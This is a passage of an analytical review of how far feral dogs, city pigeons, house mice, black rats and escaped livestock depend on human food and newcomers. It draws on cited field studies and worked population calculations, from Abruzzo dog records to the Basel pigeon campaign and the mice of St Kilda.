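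Macdonald and Carr recorded 20 unaccompanied outsiders on the highland, where people in the area reportedly often released unwanted pets. Only five settled. The resident dogs drove some outsiders away and almost certainly killed one. Two outsiders took over a range a few months after its last occupant disappeared. More outsiders may therefore settle when residents die, which would make a sink population steadier than in the simple model.

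The surrounding dog population was also large enough to sustain the feral one. The Abruzzo region had about 0.32 feral dogs per square kilometre, compared with 2.27 strays and roaming owned dogs. If the feral dogs had a λ of 0.8, they would need 0.064 newcomers per square kilometre each year to keep their numbers steady. Feral dogs could therefore persist throughout the region if less than 3% of the other dogs left the villages to join them each year.

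### Turnover in towns

In *Population dynamics of free-roaming dogs in two European regions*, Smith, Goold and colleagues (2022) studied towns in the Italian province of Pescara, also in Abruzzo, and parts of the Ukrainian city of Lviv. They used capture-recapture, a method that estimates how many animals observers miss. They photographed dogs rather than trapping them, walking fixed routes on three consecutive mornings and identifying individuals by their markings. Since few dogs come or go within three days, the share of dogs seen on one morning but missed on another shows how often observers overlook dogs that are there. The researchers did this in five rounds between April 2018 and July 2019. After allowing for missed dogs, they could estimate how many had left or joined the population between rounds.

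Researchers identified 53 dogs around Pescara and 182 in Lviv. In both places about 7% of the dogs disappeared each month, while new dogs added about 5% a month in Pescara and 6% in Lviv. At that rate of loss, only about 42% of the original dogs would still be there after a year (0.93^12).

That figure is not an annual survival rate in the usual sense, because some of the dogs that disappeared had moved away, found a home or gone to a shelter rather than died. Smith and colleagues note that a lifespan of three years, typical of free-roaming dogs in Africa and Asia, would mean only about 3% die each month. They infer that movement accounted for much of the remaining loss.

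New dogs could also have come from several sources, and the monthly rates alone don't show which. If they all came from outside, the yearly λ would be about 0.42, and the population would collapse quickly without arrivals. If they were all local pups, λ would be between about 0.8 and 0.9.

Smith and colleagues favour arrivals, because 98% of the dogs in Pescara and 95% in Lviv were adults, and they saw no visibly pregnant females. This is reasonable, but they acknowledge that mothers may have hidden their pups. Early deaths can also leave few young dogs. *Demographic characteristics of free-roaming dogs (FRD) in rural and urban India* reports that pups and young dogs made up only 17% of the dogs in a rural area and 18% in a city, and suggests that this is because many die early.

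Sterilisation also makes the European results harder to interpret. Both regions had programmes that caught, neutered and released dogs, and between 17% and 52% of the dogs at the Lviv sites wore the ear tags that mark treated animals. Low birth rates there may be partly due to these programmes. The estimates are also uncertain. In Pescara, the plausible range for monthly removal is 0 to 19%, so the gap between removal and recruitment is too small to show that the population was shrinking.

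*Abundance, survival, recruitment and effectiveness of sterilization of free-roaming dogs* (Belo, Struchiner and colleagues, 2017) also found rapid turnover in the Brazilian city of Divinópolis. The researchers captured or photographed dogs in two areas every two months for 14 months. About 151 dogs were present at the second capture and 176 at the fifth, but an estimated 375 different dogs lived there at some point during the study.

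Over five successive two-month intervals, the chance that a dog survived and stayed was about 0.75, 0.80, 0.77, 0.84 and 0.99. Multiplied together, these figures mean that only about 38% would remain after ten months. The population still grew because new dogs arrived fast enough. Belo and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to abandonment, because the areas lay next to a highway where people often left dogs, and the team never saw a female with pups. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate births from arrivals.

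Their sterilisation experiment provides a rough test. The researchers sterilised 88% of the dogs they identified in one area and none in the other. If most recruits were local pups, recruitment should have fallen in the treated area. But over three successive intervals, that area gained an estimated 18, 19 and 22 dogs, compared with 21, 21 and 25 in the untreated area, which also had more dogs at the start. The similarity supports the abandonment explanation, but not conclusively, because the estimates are imprecise and the study was short. Belo and colleagues cite modelling in which sterilisation takes up to five years to have a visible effect.

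### How many pups need to survive

Early deaths are common even where food waste is abundant. In *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans*, Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2016) followed 364 pups from 95 litters in seven places in West Bengal, India. Observers walked each area at least twice a day, recognised the pups by their coats and tracked each one until it died, disappeared or reached seven months. About 19% were still in the population at seven months.

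People caused 63% of the losses, through traffic, poisoning, beatings and taking pups away. Natural causes accounted for 32%, and the researchers had no reliable record for the rest. They counted a pup as dead if people took it away, because most of these pups were later abandoned and rarely survived, although some became pets. They also counted unexplained disappearances as deaths, and these became common from the fifth month, when young dogs start to leave their birthplace. True survival was therefore probably somewhat higher than 19%.

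Heavy pup losses do not necessarily make a population a sink, because dogs have large litters. Counting only females, a simple formula gives:

λ = adult survival + (female pups per adult female × first-year survival)

*Fecundity and longevity of roaming dogs in Jaipur, India* estimates that 47.5% of adult females have a litter each year, with an average of 2.8 female pups per litter, or about 1.33 female pups per adult female per year. The table combines this birth rate with survival rates from the Indian studies, including two earlier ones that Belo and colleagues cite.

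| Survival rates used | Adults | First year | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaipur | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Earlier West Bengal study | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| Jaipur adults, with pups from Paul and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

Plausible figures can produce either growth or decline. Belo and colleagues consider the Jaipur assumptions implausible and think the earlier West Bengal study probably overestimated survival, because it counted only dogs found dead. The 0.19 figure is also flawed, because it covers seven months instead of a full year and counts some living pups as dead. These studies therefore don't show whether Indian street dogs replace themselves.

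Adult survival matters as much as pup survival. If each adult female has 1.33 female pups a year and 70% of adults survive each year, about 23% of pups must survive their first year to keep the population steady. If 91% of adults survive, only about 7% of pups need to. The 5% pup survival rate in Abruzzo would be too low even then, although the birth rate there may have been different.

*Domestic dog demographic structure and dynamics relevant to rabies control planning* describes a survey in Iringa, Tanzania, where the dog population was growing even though 72% of dogs died in their first year. But these dogs had owners, and 63% of the adults were in fenced yards at all times, so the survey is poor evidence of whether dogs without owners could sustain such losses.

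### Needing recruits and needing food

Having far more males than females can also make a dog population depend on arrivals from elsewhere. *Domestic Dogs in Rural Communities around Protected Areas* describes 218 dogs belonging to rural households, with 7.4 males for every female. Only 14 of the 39 pups born in 2010 joined the population, while the households also had 27 young dogs from elsewhere. With so few females, the dogs would struggle to replace themselves even if their owners fed them well.

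In the arrivals model, food mainly affects λ, because hungry dogs die sooner and raise fewer pups. If closing a dump reduces λ from 0.8 to 0.5 while 20 dogs still arrive each year, the population falls from 100 to 40, so the dependent fraction for refuse is 0.6. If the dump stays open but arrivals stop, the population eventually falls to zero, so the dependent fraction for arrivals is 1. Other dogs may raise enough pups on refuse to need no newcomers, but starve when the dump closes.

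The studies differ in which of these two kinds of dependence they can detect:

| Study | Dependence on recruits | Dependence on food |
|---|---|---|
| Abruzzo, 1984–87 | Direct evidence for one group, from separate records of births, deaths and newcomers | Dogs fed at dumps, but nobody tested what they would do without them |
| Smith and colleagues | Suggestive, because most dogs were adults | Not tested |
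| Belo and colleagues | Suggestive, because sterilisation did not noticeably reduce recruitment | Not tested |
| Paul and colleagues | Pup losses only, without adult deaths or arrivals | Not tested |

To test directly whether a free-roaming dog population depends on recruits, researchers would need to stop new dogs from arriving while leaving the food in place, for example by confining or sterilising owned dogs across a whole district and preventing abandonment. They would then need to follow the free-roaming dogs for several years, because with a λ of 0.8 numbers would fall by only 20% in the first year, which could easily go undetected in surveys as imprecise as those in Pescara and Lviv. To test whether the population depends on food, researchers would need to cut refuse or feeding while dogs remain free to arrive.

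## What happens when human food is cut

Cutting human food while people stay in place is a partial version of the removal test. Most of the evidence comes from city pigeons, because several cities have campaigned against feeding them and the COVID-19 lockdowns abruptly removed much of the waste they eat.

### The Basel campaign

In 1988 an animal protection society in Basel, Switzerland, campaigned to persuade residents to stop feeding pigeons, with help from the city's health department and university. Haag-Wackernagel (2012), who worked on the campaign as a biologist, describes it in *The Feral Pigeon*. The organisers used posters, brochures, newspapers and television to explain that heavy feeding led to crowding, disease and parasites. The campaign relied on persuasion, although some later accounts, such as *Screening of Healthy Feral Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, a study of a bird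 virus in Zurich, say that Basel banned feeding.

Researchers regularly counted 13 pigeon flocks in Basel, which shrank from 1,400 birds to 708 in 50 months. The better-known claim that the city's pigeons fell from 20,000 to 10,000 is an extrapolation from these flocks.

During the campaign, game wardens also trapped pigeons so that fewer would starve as food became scarce. They limited the catch to 20% of the population a year. The city also opened eight pigeon lofts in public buildings, where keepers replaced fertile eggs with infertile ones and removed 10,749 eggs between 1991 and 1996. The lofts probably had little effect. A city spokesperson quoted by the advocacy site Wild beim Wild said they reached only about 10% of the pigeons.

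Trapping is harder to rule out as a cause. The counted flocks fell from 1,400 birds to 708 in 50 months, or about 15% a year ((708 ÷ 1,400)^(12/50) ≈ 0.85). Wardens removing nearly 20% of the birds a year could have caused the whole decline if no extra young or newcomers had replaced the trapped birds.

Haag-Wackernagel argues that other birds would have replaced the trapped ones, because a pair can raise up to 12 young a year. Basel's police had been shooting pigeons since 1927, yet the city still had about 20,000 when the campaign began. The evidence from after the trapping stopped is more persuasive. In Tierschutz beider Basel's *Tauben in der Stadt* (2016), Haag-Wackernagel reported that the wardens no longer caught pigeons and put the population at 5,000 to 8,000. If trapping had been the main cause of the decline, numbers should have climbed back.

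Nobody knows how much food the campaign removed. The organisers judged its success with the public from press articles, letters and telephone calls, which show a change of opinion but don't measure food. Some feeding and refuse certainly remained, so the halving doesn't show how many pigeons Basel would have without human food. Haag-Wackernagel believes many cities would have no pigeons without it. He also reports that Lucerne, which copied Basel's approach, went from 7,000 pigeons to 2,000–3,000 in five years.

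### Fewer young, and some starvation

Food shortages reduce pigeon numbers mainly by reducing births, according to Haag-Wackernagel's 2016 account. Birds that spend most of the day searching for food have less time to raise young. He describes a colony that lost most of its food when a port on the Rhine closed. Many pairs stopped breeding, some for years. But the adults were healthier than those in a colony with a regular food supply, probably because constant breeding exhausts the parents.

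A colony like this shrinks only as older birds die and no young replace them. Haag-Wackernagel treats 20% as a fairly high yearly death rate for city pigeons. At that rate, a colony that raised no young would take about three years to halve. Someone who counted the birds a few months after the port closed would find most of them still there, in good health, and might wrongly conclude that they had never needed the port.

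Sudden losses of food can also kill adults. One elderly man in Basel put out up to 40 kg of grain a day, enough for some 1,330 pigeons eating about 30 g each. After he died in 2006, several pigeons starved over the next few weeks. Haag-Wackernagel concludes that the man had made a large number of pigeons dependent on him. But several deaths among more than a thousand birds suggest that most found food elsewhere, at least at first.

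Pigeon numbers also fell in the early twentieth century, when draught horses disappeared and asphalt replaced cobbles. The horses' spilled feed and half-digested oats had been an important food, and scraps had collected between the cobbles. In that period, when people wasted little, town pigeons also flew out to feed in the surrounding fields, but much of what they ate there was farmers' grain.

### The Singapore lockdown

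Singapore's first lockdown, the "Circuit Breaker", ran from 7 April to 1 June 2020 and stopped people from eating at the city's open food centres. *Restricted human activities shift the foraging strategies of feral pigeons* (2021) describes surveys of pigeons and three other bird species at different types of site. Pigeon numbers fell progressively at food centres and at places where people habitually fed birds. Fawthrop and colleagues say the loss of food "likely" caused the drop of more than half at food centres.

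Many of the pigeons may have moved elsewhere rather than starved. Ordinary deaths cannot explain such a large drop, because at a death rate of 20% a year, only about 3% of the birds would die in eight weeks, even if no young replaced them.

The surveys included refuse collection centres and green spaces, where displaced pigeons might have gone. The study's abstract reports a moderate increase in Javan mynas, another common city bird, at refuse centres, but no increase in pigeons at either type of site. This is some evidence against a mass move to those places, though pigeons scattered over lawns and housing estates would be easy to miss. The remaining pigeons spent more time foraging and moving and less time resting, as hungry birds searching more widely would.

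A follow-up study, *Urban bird commensals maintain coexistence under extreme food shortages* (2024), gives more direct evidence of movement. Researchers surveyed 63 food centres before the pandemic, during two periods of restrictions, and after the government required diners to return their trays. Pigeon counts fell significantly during the restrictions, and the birds foraged more on grass verges outside. The researchers counted only birds inside the centres or within 10 metres of them, so they would have missed a pigeon that walked 20 metres to a lawn. Tang and colleagues found that Singapore's pigeons disperse little, but their genetic evidence concerned where birds breed, so it doesn't rule out longer trips for food.

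Reports from other cities also point to movement. According to the virus study, a gamekeeper in Zurich saw pigeons extend their usual range into the countryside during the pandemic. Down To Earth's *How COVID lockdowns triggered changes in peregrine falcon diets* reports that London's pigeons had to travel farther, to residential areas, when the centre emptied. The drop was quickest in Hong Kong, too quick for starvation to be a likely cause. Cheung's *Hong Kong's pigeon population drops in hotspots across city* reports only scattered pigeons at four popular feeding sites when a ban on feeding wild animals took effect.

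Rare Bird Alert's *The Birds That Vanished When We Stayed Home* describes a comparison of birds in 36 parks in Poznań, Poland, in 2019 and during the 2020 lockdown. Pigeons, sparrows and crows declined, while insect-eating birds remained fairly stable. This suggests that the decline was caused by less food from people, but it doesn't show whether the missing birds had died or were feeding outside the parks.

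Singapore's Ministry of National Development nevertheless concluded that human food is a key driver of growth in wild bird populations. That may well be true, but the lockdown evidence mainly shows that food determines where pigeons gather. If we used the food centre counts to put the dependent fraction above 0.5, we would be counting every bird that moved as dead.

The government has since run a longer programme in three parts of the city. According to Malay Mail (2025), estimated pigeon numbers there fell by about 50%. The programme tightened food waste handling and took action in 50 cases of illegal feeding, but it also included "direct population control" (Mothership, *50% dip in pigeon population in areas that piloted pigeon control plan*, 2025). As in Basel, this makes it hard to isolate the effect of food.

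### A comparison between districts in Barcelona

A trial in Barcelona dealt with some of these problems by including a comparison district. In *Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons* (2016), Senar, Montalvo and colleagues tested a public information campaign against feeding. Over one year, people in two districts gave pigeons significantly less food. Pigeon density fell by 40% in those districts but did not change in the comparison district. A detailed analysis of one of the two districts linked the fall mainly to the reduction in food, not to culling.

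Numbers in the third district stayed stable, so weather or a citywide disease is an unlikely explanation. There is also no sign that pigeons moved there, though they could have gone somewhere else. Some probably moved or starved, because a population with a 20% death rate would shrink by only 20% in a year even if it produced no young. The pigeons caught at the end were in poorer condition than those caught at the start, which suggests that they were short of food.

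### Killing pigeons and preventing births

Culling removes birds but leaves their food in place, so in the arrivals model the population returns to its old level. Haag-Wackernagel cites an English study by Murton and colleagues in which cullers killed 9,000 pigeons over three years to reduce a population from 2,600 to 1,300. At least 7,700 young birds and newcomers must have joined during that time.

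He also calculates that if each pair raised two young a year, cullers would have to kill more than 100% of the pre-breeding population annually to reduce it. This ignores natural deaths. If natural deaths equalled 20% of that population, cullers would need to kill just over 80%, which is still far more than most cities could catch.

How quickly a culled site refills depends on how close the nearest other pigeons are. Farfán Aguilar, Duarte and Díaz-Ruiz (2022), in *Source Areas as a Key Factor Contributing to the Recovery Time*, examined 11 buildings in southern Spain where a company had trapped pigeons until no more than eight remained. They measured the time until complaints about pigeons led to another round of trapping:

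| Distance to the nearest untrapped colony | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| Under 500 m | 136 days |
| 500 to 1,000 m | 722 days |
| Over 1,000 m | 1,062 days |

The sample is small, and the timing of complaints depends on people's patience as well as on pigeon numbers, but the difference in recovery time between the nearest colonies and the others was large and statistically significant. Recovery also seemed to take longer where trappers had removed every pigeon, but that difference was not significant. Pigeons living nearby apparently refill a building quickly, while more isolated sites recover only as the few remaining birds breed.

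Barcelona relied on capturing and killing pigeons until 2015. González-Crespo and Lavín (2022), in *Use of Fertility Control (Nicarbazin) in Barcelona*, call this ineffective because young birds replaced the ones killed. But they also cite surveys in which the city's pigeons increased from about 86,000 in 2015 to 103,000 in 2017, when no control programme was operating. The margins of error overlap, but if the increase was real, culling may have been holding numbers down. Pascual, Montalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Intensity-Dependent Success Of Feral Pigeon Population Control By Culling In Barcelona City*, agree that neighbouring birds can quickly fill gaps, but argue that much of the evidence comes from small cities or limited culls. They found that the success of culling depends on its intensity.

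Barcelona then began using nicarbazin, a drug that stops pigeon eggs from developing and wears off when the birds stop eating it. González-Crespo and Lavín fed some colonies treated corn and others plain corn from automatic feeders. In the first year, treated colonies shrank by 22% on average and the others grew by 13%. Young birds made up 11% of the treated colonies and 36% of the untreated ones. The city then treated all 34 colonies, and the researchers report an average decline of 55% by the end of 2019.

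That figure may be slightly too high. The team stopped treating four very small colonies in the last year and counted them as empty when it calculated that there were 1,936 fewer pigeons. Across the 30 colonies counted to the end, the number of pigeons fell by about 47%. Numbers also rebounded by 30% during the winter of 2018–19, when the birds were not receiving the full treatment.

*Nicarbazin has no effect on reducing feral pigeon populations in Barcelona* (2020), by another team, studied the same programme and reached the opposite conclusion. The team counted pigeons within 200 metres of each feeder, before treatment and a year later, and also in areas farther away. *Nicarbazin-Based Fertility Control for Urban Pigeon Management* (Pellizzari, Albonetti and Hankaz, 2026) suggests that one year was too short to detect a decline. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because González-Crespo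 and Lavín reported a 22% fall in the first year. They had counted only the birds that gathered at the feeders, so where pigeons are counted probably matters as much as the length of the study.

Pellizzari and colleagues, who work in fertility control, consider it better supported than many other ways of managing pigeons. They agree that culling usually has only a temporary effect and that cutting food can reduce the number of birds an area supports. They acknowledge that researchers know too little about how immigration affects the results. We learn less about whether pigeons depend on people from fertility control than from cutting food. The Barcelona programme gave each pigeon about 10 g of corn a day, roughly a third of what it needs, so any decline occurred despite extra food. Such a decline shows that the colonies needed young birds to maintain their numbers, but it isn't evidence that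 they needed people to feed them.

### How dependent the pigeons were

The food campaigns allow rough estimates of the dependent fraction, but only for the food they removed:

| Case | Change in numbers | Period | Dependent fraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, counted flocks | 1,400 to 708 | 50 months | 0.49 | Wardens also trapped birds |
| Basel, whole city | 20,000 to 5,000–8,000 | About 28 years | 0.60–0.75 | The first figure is an extrapolation, and other conditions may have changed |
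| Lucerne | 7,000 to 2,000–3,000 | 5 years | 0.57–0.71 | The city also opened lofts |
| Barcelona, two districts | Down 40% | 1 year | 0.40 | Some birds may have moved, and numbers may not have settled |

Trapping and movement make the fraction look too high, while short studies can make it look too low. At Basel's average rate of decline, a study that ended after one year would have found a fraction of only 0.15. All four estimates would probably be higher if the campaigns had removed every kind of human food, since most of what Basel's pigeons eat comes directly or indirectly from people. Deliberate feeding seems to have supported about half of the pigeons in these cities, and many of the rest seem to have lived on food waste.

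These estimates may not apply to dogs and cats. None of the studies of them described so far counted the animals both before and after a dump closed or regular feeding ended. Pigeons can fly to distant fields and stop breeding until food improves, but a dog at a closed dump has to find other food within walking distance. Counting dogs only at the dump would have the same problem as the counts at Singapore's food centres. Radio collars fitted before the closure would show which dogs died and which left.

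## What happens when people leave

When people abandon a place, the animals there lose refuse, stored food, heated buildings and new strays at once, so abandonment is the closest thing to a test of removing all human support.

The clearest evidence comes from house mice and black rats. These are wild species that came to live alongside people, not feral livestock or former pets, so they don't show directly what dogs or chickens would do. But mice breed fast enough to show the effect of people leaving within a few years, and rats leave bones that archaeologists can date. People also left dogs at Chernobyl and farm animals at Fukushima, but those cases are less clear because people went on feeding or killing some of the animals.

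### The mice of St Kilda

St Kilda is a group of small islands about 65 km west of the Outer Hebrides in Scotland. Its last 36 residents left at their own request on 29 August 1930. Two kinds of mouse stayed behind, both probably descended from stowaways on boats. The house mouse lived in and around the houses, while the field mouse, also called the wood mouse, lived across the main island. The house mouse died out, but the field mouse moved into the empty houses and still lives on the island.

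Accounts differ on how long the house mouse survived after the evacuation. The University of St Andrews, which has a specimen, gives eight years, while Indiana Public Media says all the mice had died within three. Recently Extinct Species' *Mus musculus muralis Barrett-Hamilton, 1899* puts the last record in August 1931, only a year after people left, though a few mice may have lived on unseen. In 1933 the naturalists Harrisson and Moy-Thomas published a paper whose title still referred to the mice's "prospects of extinction", which suggests that some were alive when they did their fieldwork. The eight-year figure may come from a later visit that found none.

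The timing bears on the cause. Free-living house mice typically live about 14 to 18 months, according to Lister and Hall (2014), in *Variation in body and tooth size with island area in small mammals*. If the mice stopped breeding when the people left, nearly all would have died by early 1932. If they lasted eight years, they must have bred for several generations without people, but too slowly to replace their losses. The 1931 record is consistent with both explanations.

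### Lost food, lost shelter or competition

The University of St Andrews attributes the house mice's extinction to their reliance on human habitation for food, and Indiana Public Media adds the loss of warm houses. Neither explains why field mice did so well on the same island, where there was evidently enough wild food for a mouse. *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods* (Bicknell, Walker and colleagues, 2020) analysed blood from 588 field mice caught between 2010 and 2012. Mice near the seabird colonies got much of their food from seabirds, while those elsewhere ate plants, invertebrates and dead sheep. A house mouse could eat most of this too, although the food available in 1930 may have been different.

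Berry and Tricker, who studied the mice of several Scottish islands in the 1960s, thought that competition with field mice for resources had helped to kill off the house mice. Fair Isle Bird Observatory's *Mice*, which draws on Berry's work, says that the reasons are not precisely known, but that field mice may have invaded the house mice's habitat and prevented them from breeding.

An experiment in southern England gives some support to the competition explanation. For *Experimental colonisation of contrasting habitats by house mice*, Tattersall, Smith and Nowell (1997) built 18 straw stacks, nine in derelict buildings and nine in woodland. They released three male and nine female house mice into each stack and supplied wheat, so both groups had food and shelter. Field mice lived around all the sites, but the researchers caught none inside the buildings.

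After 10 days, 83% of the original woodland mice remained, compared with 39% of those in buildings, where more had probably wandered off. By day 64, 6% of the original mice remained in the woods and 32% in the buildings. Every woodland population died out within three months. The mice in buildings generally bred and became established, and some spread into the grassland outside.

Tattersall and colleagues think that field mice kept the woodland house mice crowded into their stacks, where weasels could easily kill them. Four of the eight woodland stacks they took apart contained weasel nests and droppings, while the stacks in buildings showed no sign of predators. Outdoors around seven of the buildings, house mice were also scarcest where field mice were most common. But the researchers didn't remove field mice or weasels from any site, so they could not measure the effect of either.

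St Kilda had no weasels, so this can't be the whole explanation there. The experiment shows that house mice can persist in a derelict building if someone keeps supplying grain. On St Kilda the buildings remained, but nobody was supplying food. Stored food may have let the house mice keep the houses to themselves until it ran out, when they had to compete with field mice that could already live on what the island provided. On this account, the house mice's disappearance required both the loss of food and the competition.

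### The mice that survived on Faray

Faray, a small island in Orkney, also lost its residents, but its house mice survived. Nobody has lived there since 1947, except farmers who stay during the lambing season, according to *Behavioural and physiological characteristics of standard and chromosomally divergent populations* (Ganem, 1998). Ganem trapped mice there in August 1992. The few buildings had no mice after several years of intensive poisoning, but house mice were living along the shore, and 18% of the females were pregnant. Traps on Faray caught 7 mice per 100 trap-nights (a trap-night is one trap set for one night), compared with 3.8 on farms on the inhabited island of Eday that month.

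The most obvious difference from St Kilda is that Faray has no field mice, as Lister and Hall list no rodents there besides the house mouse. Eday does have field mice, and they were the only mice Ganem caught when trapping intensively on its moors and fields. House mice on Eday lived around farms. House mice therefore seem to need farms only where field mice are present.

The comparison has weaknesses. Lister and Hall report that five people lived on Faray in 1961, which conflicts with Ganem's account and suggests the island may not have been empty for the whole period. Farmers still graze sheep there, and the two islands may differ in other ways, such as how much food washes up on the shore. But evidence from farther away supports the same conclusion. Tattersall and colleagues note that house mice live independently of people in New Zealand woodland, where there are no other small rodents,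 although at only 0.6 to 3.3 mice per hectare.

All the house mice on St Kilda depended on people. On Faray not all did, but nobody can say what fraction did without a count from before the residents left. Berry (1981), in *Town Mouse, Country Mouse*, rejected the accepted idea that the house mouse is a single worldwide species that owes its success largely to living with people. Faray supports his objection to the claim about living with people, but St Kilda shows that some populations did owe their survival to people.

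### Black rats after the Roman Empire

The black rat spread into Europe from southern Asia and reached the lands north of the Mediterranean with the Romans. When the western empire broke up in the fifth century, people stayed in Europe, but many towns shrank and the large grain shipments between them stopped, so the rats lost much of what they had lived on.

*Palaeogenomic analysis of black rat (Rattus rattus) reveals multiple European introductions* (Yu, Jamieson and colleagues, 2022) combined the record of rat bones with ancient DNA. Archaeologists find black rat bones throughout the Roman Empire from the first to the fifth century, but rarely beyond its northern borders. After that the bones become scarce in the west, and rats may have vanished from northern provinces such as Britain. Even in Italy, a smaller share of sites contains rat bones. They reappear in the ninth and tenth centuries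 at trading settlements in northern Europe, including Birka in Sweden, far outside the rats' Roman range.

Bones alone are weak evidence that rats declined, because archaeologists have relatively few animal remains from the fifth to eighth centuries in many regions. Rats could seem rare because nobody has dug in the right places. However, they are also rare at early medieval sites where researchers found other small mammals.

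DNA provides a separate check on whether rats had merely become harder to find. If they had, medieval rats should descend mainly from the Roman rats of the same region. Yu and colleagues sequenced the nuclear genomes of 36 ancient rats from the first to the seventeenth century. Those from temperate Europe fell into two genetic groups, one Roman and early Byzantine and the other medieval and later. The second group largely replaced the first sometime between the sixth and tenth centuries.

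The replacement was not complete. In the researchers' best-fitting model, about 8% of the ancestry of northern medieval rats comes from the Roman rats of western Europe. Some of these earlier rats must have survived, most likely in a part of France or the Iberian Peninsula that the researchers did not sample. The newcomers probably came from southern Europe, where rats had persisted, and spread north as trade revived.

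A genetic replacement doesn't prove that the old population had collapsed first, since newcomers can also displace a thriving one, much as brown rats displaced black rats after arriving in the eighteenth century. The missing bones and new DNA together make a collapse convincing.

The cause is harder to establish. Yu and colleagues consider three possibilities:

- the decline of towns and bulk trade, which began in the west in the fifth century
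- a colder climate from the middle of the sixth century
- the Justinianic Plague, which began in 541 and probably infected rats that had never met the disease.

They conclude that their samples are too few and too scattered in time to separate these causes. The order of events gives some support to trade as the cause, because rat bones became scarcer in the west from the fifth century, before the cooling and the plague began. In the Balkans and Anatolia, where the eastern empire kept its towns, rats remained common until at least the sixth century. In the northern provinces, grain weevils also arrived with the Romans, apparently disappeared afterwards and returned in the Middle Ages. Plague would not have killed weevils directly, so the loss of stored grain is a better explanation for the decline of both pests. But cold could also have harmed both, and plague could have reduced grain storage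 by killing farmers and townspeople.

Yu and colleagues suggest looking for rat remains dating from after the mid-sixth century in eastern regions where towns continued. If rats disappeared there too, the decline of towns could not be the main cause of their disappearance elsewhere. If rats remained common there despite the plague, disease would be a less likely cause.

In either case, rats in northern Europe seem to have depended on towns and the grain trade. Farmers and villages remained throughout these centuries, but apparently could not support many rats on their own. In the warmer south, rats survived the same political collapse.

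### The dogs of Chernobyl

After the nuclear accident in April 1986, Soviet authorities evacuated the area around Chernobyl and ordered the killing of pets left behind. Hundreds of free-roaming dogs live there today, but they don't show that dogs can live without people, because people never entirely left. The plant's other reactors kept producing electricity until 2000, and thousands of people have worked in the zone since. Workers and visitors feed the dogs, and a charity has vaccinated and sterilised many of them.

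Spatola, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *The dogs of Chernobyl*, compared the DNA of 302 dogs from the power plant and places 15 to 45 km away. The dogs at the plant were genetically distinct from those in Chernobyl City, and more similar to one another. The researchers also identified 15 families, the largest with members at every sampling site within the exclusion zone.

These results suggest that the dogs breed locally, since a population of mostly recent strays is unlikely to have become so distinct. The results don't show whether births make up for deaths. Finding that out would take records like those from Abruzzo. Some dogs also carry DNA from modern breeds, so pets or their descendants have joined the population at some point.

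The genetic study doesn't show whether the dogs need human food either. Its samples came from dogs around the plant and in settlements, where people are, and would have missed any that lived by hunting in the forest. A better test would compare dogs near staffed buildings with any living in the empty villages, and follow both groups through the winter.

### Livestock and pigs at Fukushima

In March 2011, Japanese authorities ordered everyone within 20 km of the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to leave. Farmers left behind roughly 3,500 cattle, 30,000 pigs and several hundred thousand chickens. Many starved in their barns. In May the government ordered the surviving livestock killed, with their owners' consent, but some farmers refused and kept feeding their cattle.

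The deaths in the barns are weak evidence of whether these animals could have lived in the wild, because a cow locked in a stall starves even if there is good pasture outside. The later killing and feeding also make it impossible to calculate what fraction of the animals that got out depended on people.

Some pigs escaped and met wild boar, which belong to the same species. In *Introgression dynamics from invasive pigs into wild boar*, Anderson, Negishi and colleagues (2021) used DNA to show that the two had interbred and that the pigs' genetic contribution was shrinking. This happens when a few pigs join a large boar population. A first-generation hybrid is half pig, and if its descendants keep mating with boar, that share halves each generation, falling to about 3% by the fifth. DNA that passes only from mother to young is not diluted this way, so it can still reveal a domestic sow among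 a boar's distant ancestors.

The escaped pigs left descendants that could live without a farm, but they survived as wild boar, with mostly wild boar genes, and not as a lasting population of feral pigs. The Fukushima case doesn't show whether the pigs could have established themselves in a forest without boar.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Time since people left or trade declined | Did people leave? | What replaced human food | Outcome |
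|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Kilda house mice | 1 to 8 years | Yes, though staff now work on the island | Wild food was available, but field mice ate it too | Died out |
| Faray house mice | 45 years | Mostly, but farmers return for lambing | Probably food along the shore, with no rival rodents | Still breeding |
| Black rats in northern Europe | Several centuries | No, but towns and the grain trade shrank | Apparently not enough to support many rats | Nearly vanished, then largely replaced |
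| Chernobyl dogs | More than 30 years | No | Workers and visitors still supply food | Still breeding |
| Fukushima pigs | Less than 10 years at the time of the DNA study | Mostly, for several years | Wild food | Absorbed into the wild boar population |

The length of time since an evacuation is a poor measure of how well animals manage without people. The Chernobyl dogs have lasted for decades since the evacuation there, but people still feed them. St Kilda's house mice were tested for a much shorter time, but they lost human support far more completely.

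When people left, the fate of the animals that had lived off them seems to have depended as much on which other animals were present as on the amount of wild food. On St Kilda, field mice could take over the house mice's food and shelter but could not breed with them, so the house mice left no descendants. At Fukushima, the pigs could breed with their closest competitors. Domestic animals that breed with wild relatives can therefore disappear as a separate population while some of their genes survive.

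## Goats, pigs and dogs that live far from people

Most of the animals in the abandoned places either lived among close competitors or still had people nearby. Remote islands are a simpler test. Sailors and settlers left domestic animals on many of them, often as food for later visitors, and the animals had to live on what they found there.

### The goats of Pinta

Pinta, in the northern Galápagos, covers 59 km², and plants grow on a little over half of it. It has no native land mammals. Campbell, Donlan and colleagues (2004), in *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador*, write that people most likely released the goats in 1959. By 1971 there were at least 20,000. *Eradication of feral goats from small islands* gives the number of founders as three. If both numbers are right, the growth rate over 12 years was:

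yearly multiplication = (20,000 ÷ 3)^(1/12) ≈ 2.08

The goats more than doubled every year. Even if none of them died and half were female, the females, including those too young to breed, would have had to average more than two kids each a year. Goats often have twins and can breed more than once a year, so this is possible, but only if few goats died. There may have been more than three founders, or fewer than 20,000 goats in 1971, but neither correction would change the growth rate much. With ten founders, the population would have multiplied by 1.88 each year, and with half as many goats in 1971, by 1.97.

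The number of goats killed is also in doubt. Hunters began an eradication campaign in 1971 and reported killing 41,390 goats by 1979, including 21,823 in 1972 alone. Campbell and colleagues warn that the hunters may have inflated these numbers, since nobody verified the kills by, for example, collecting the tails. The total is also larger than the number alive at any one time, because the survivors kept breeding. But even if the hunters reported two goats for every one they shot, they killed more than 20,000 on an uninhabited island.

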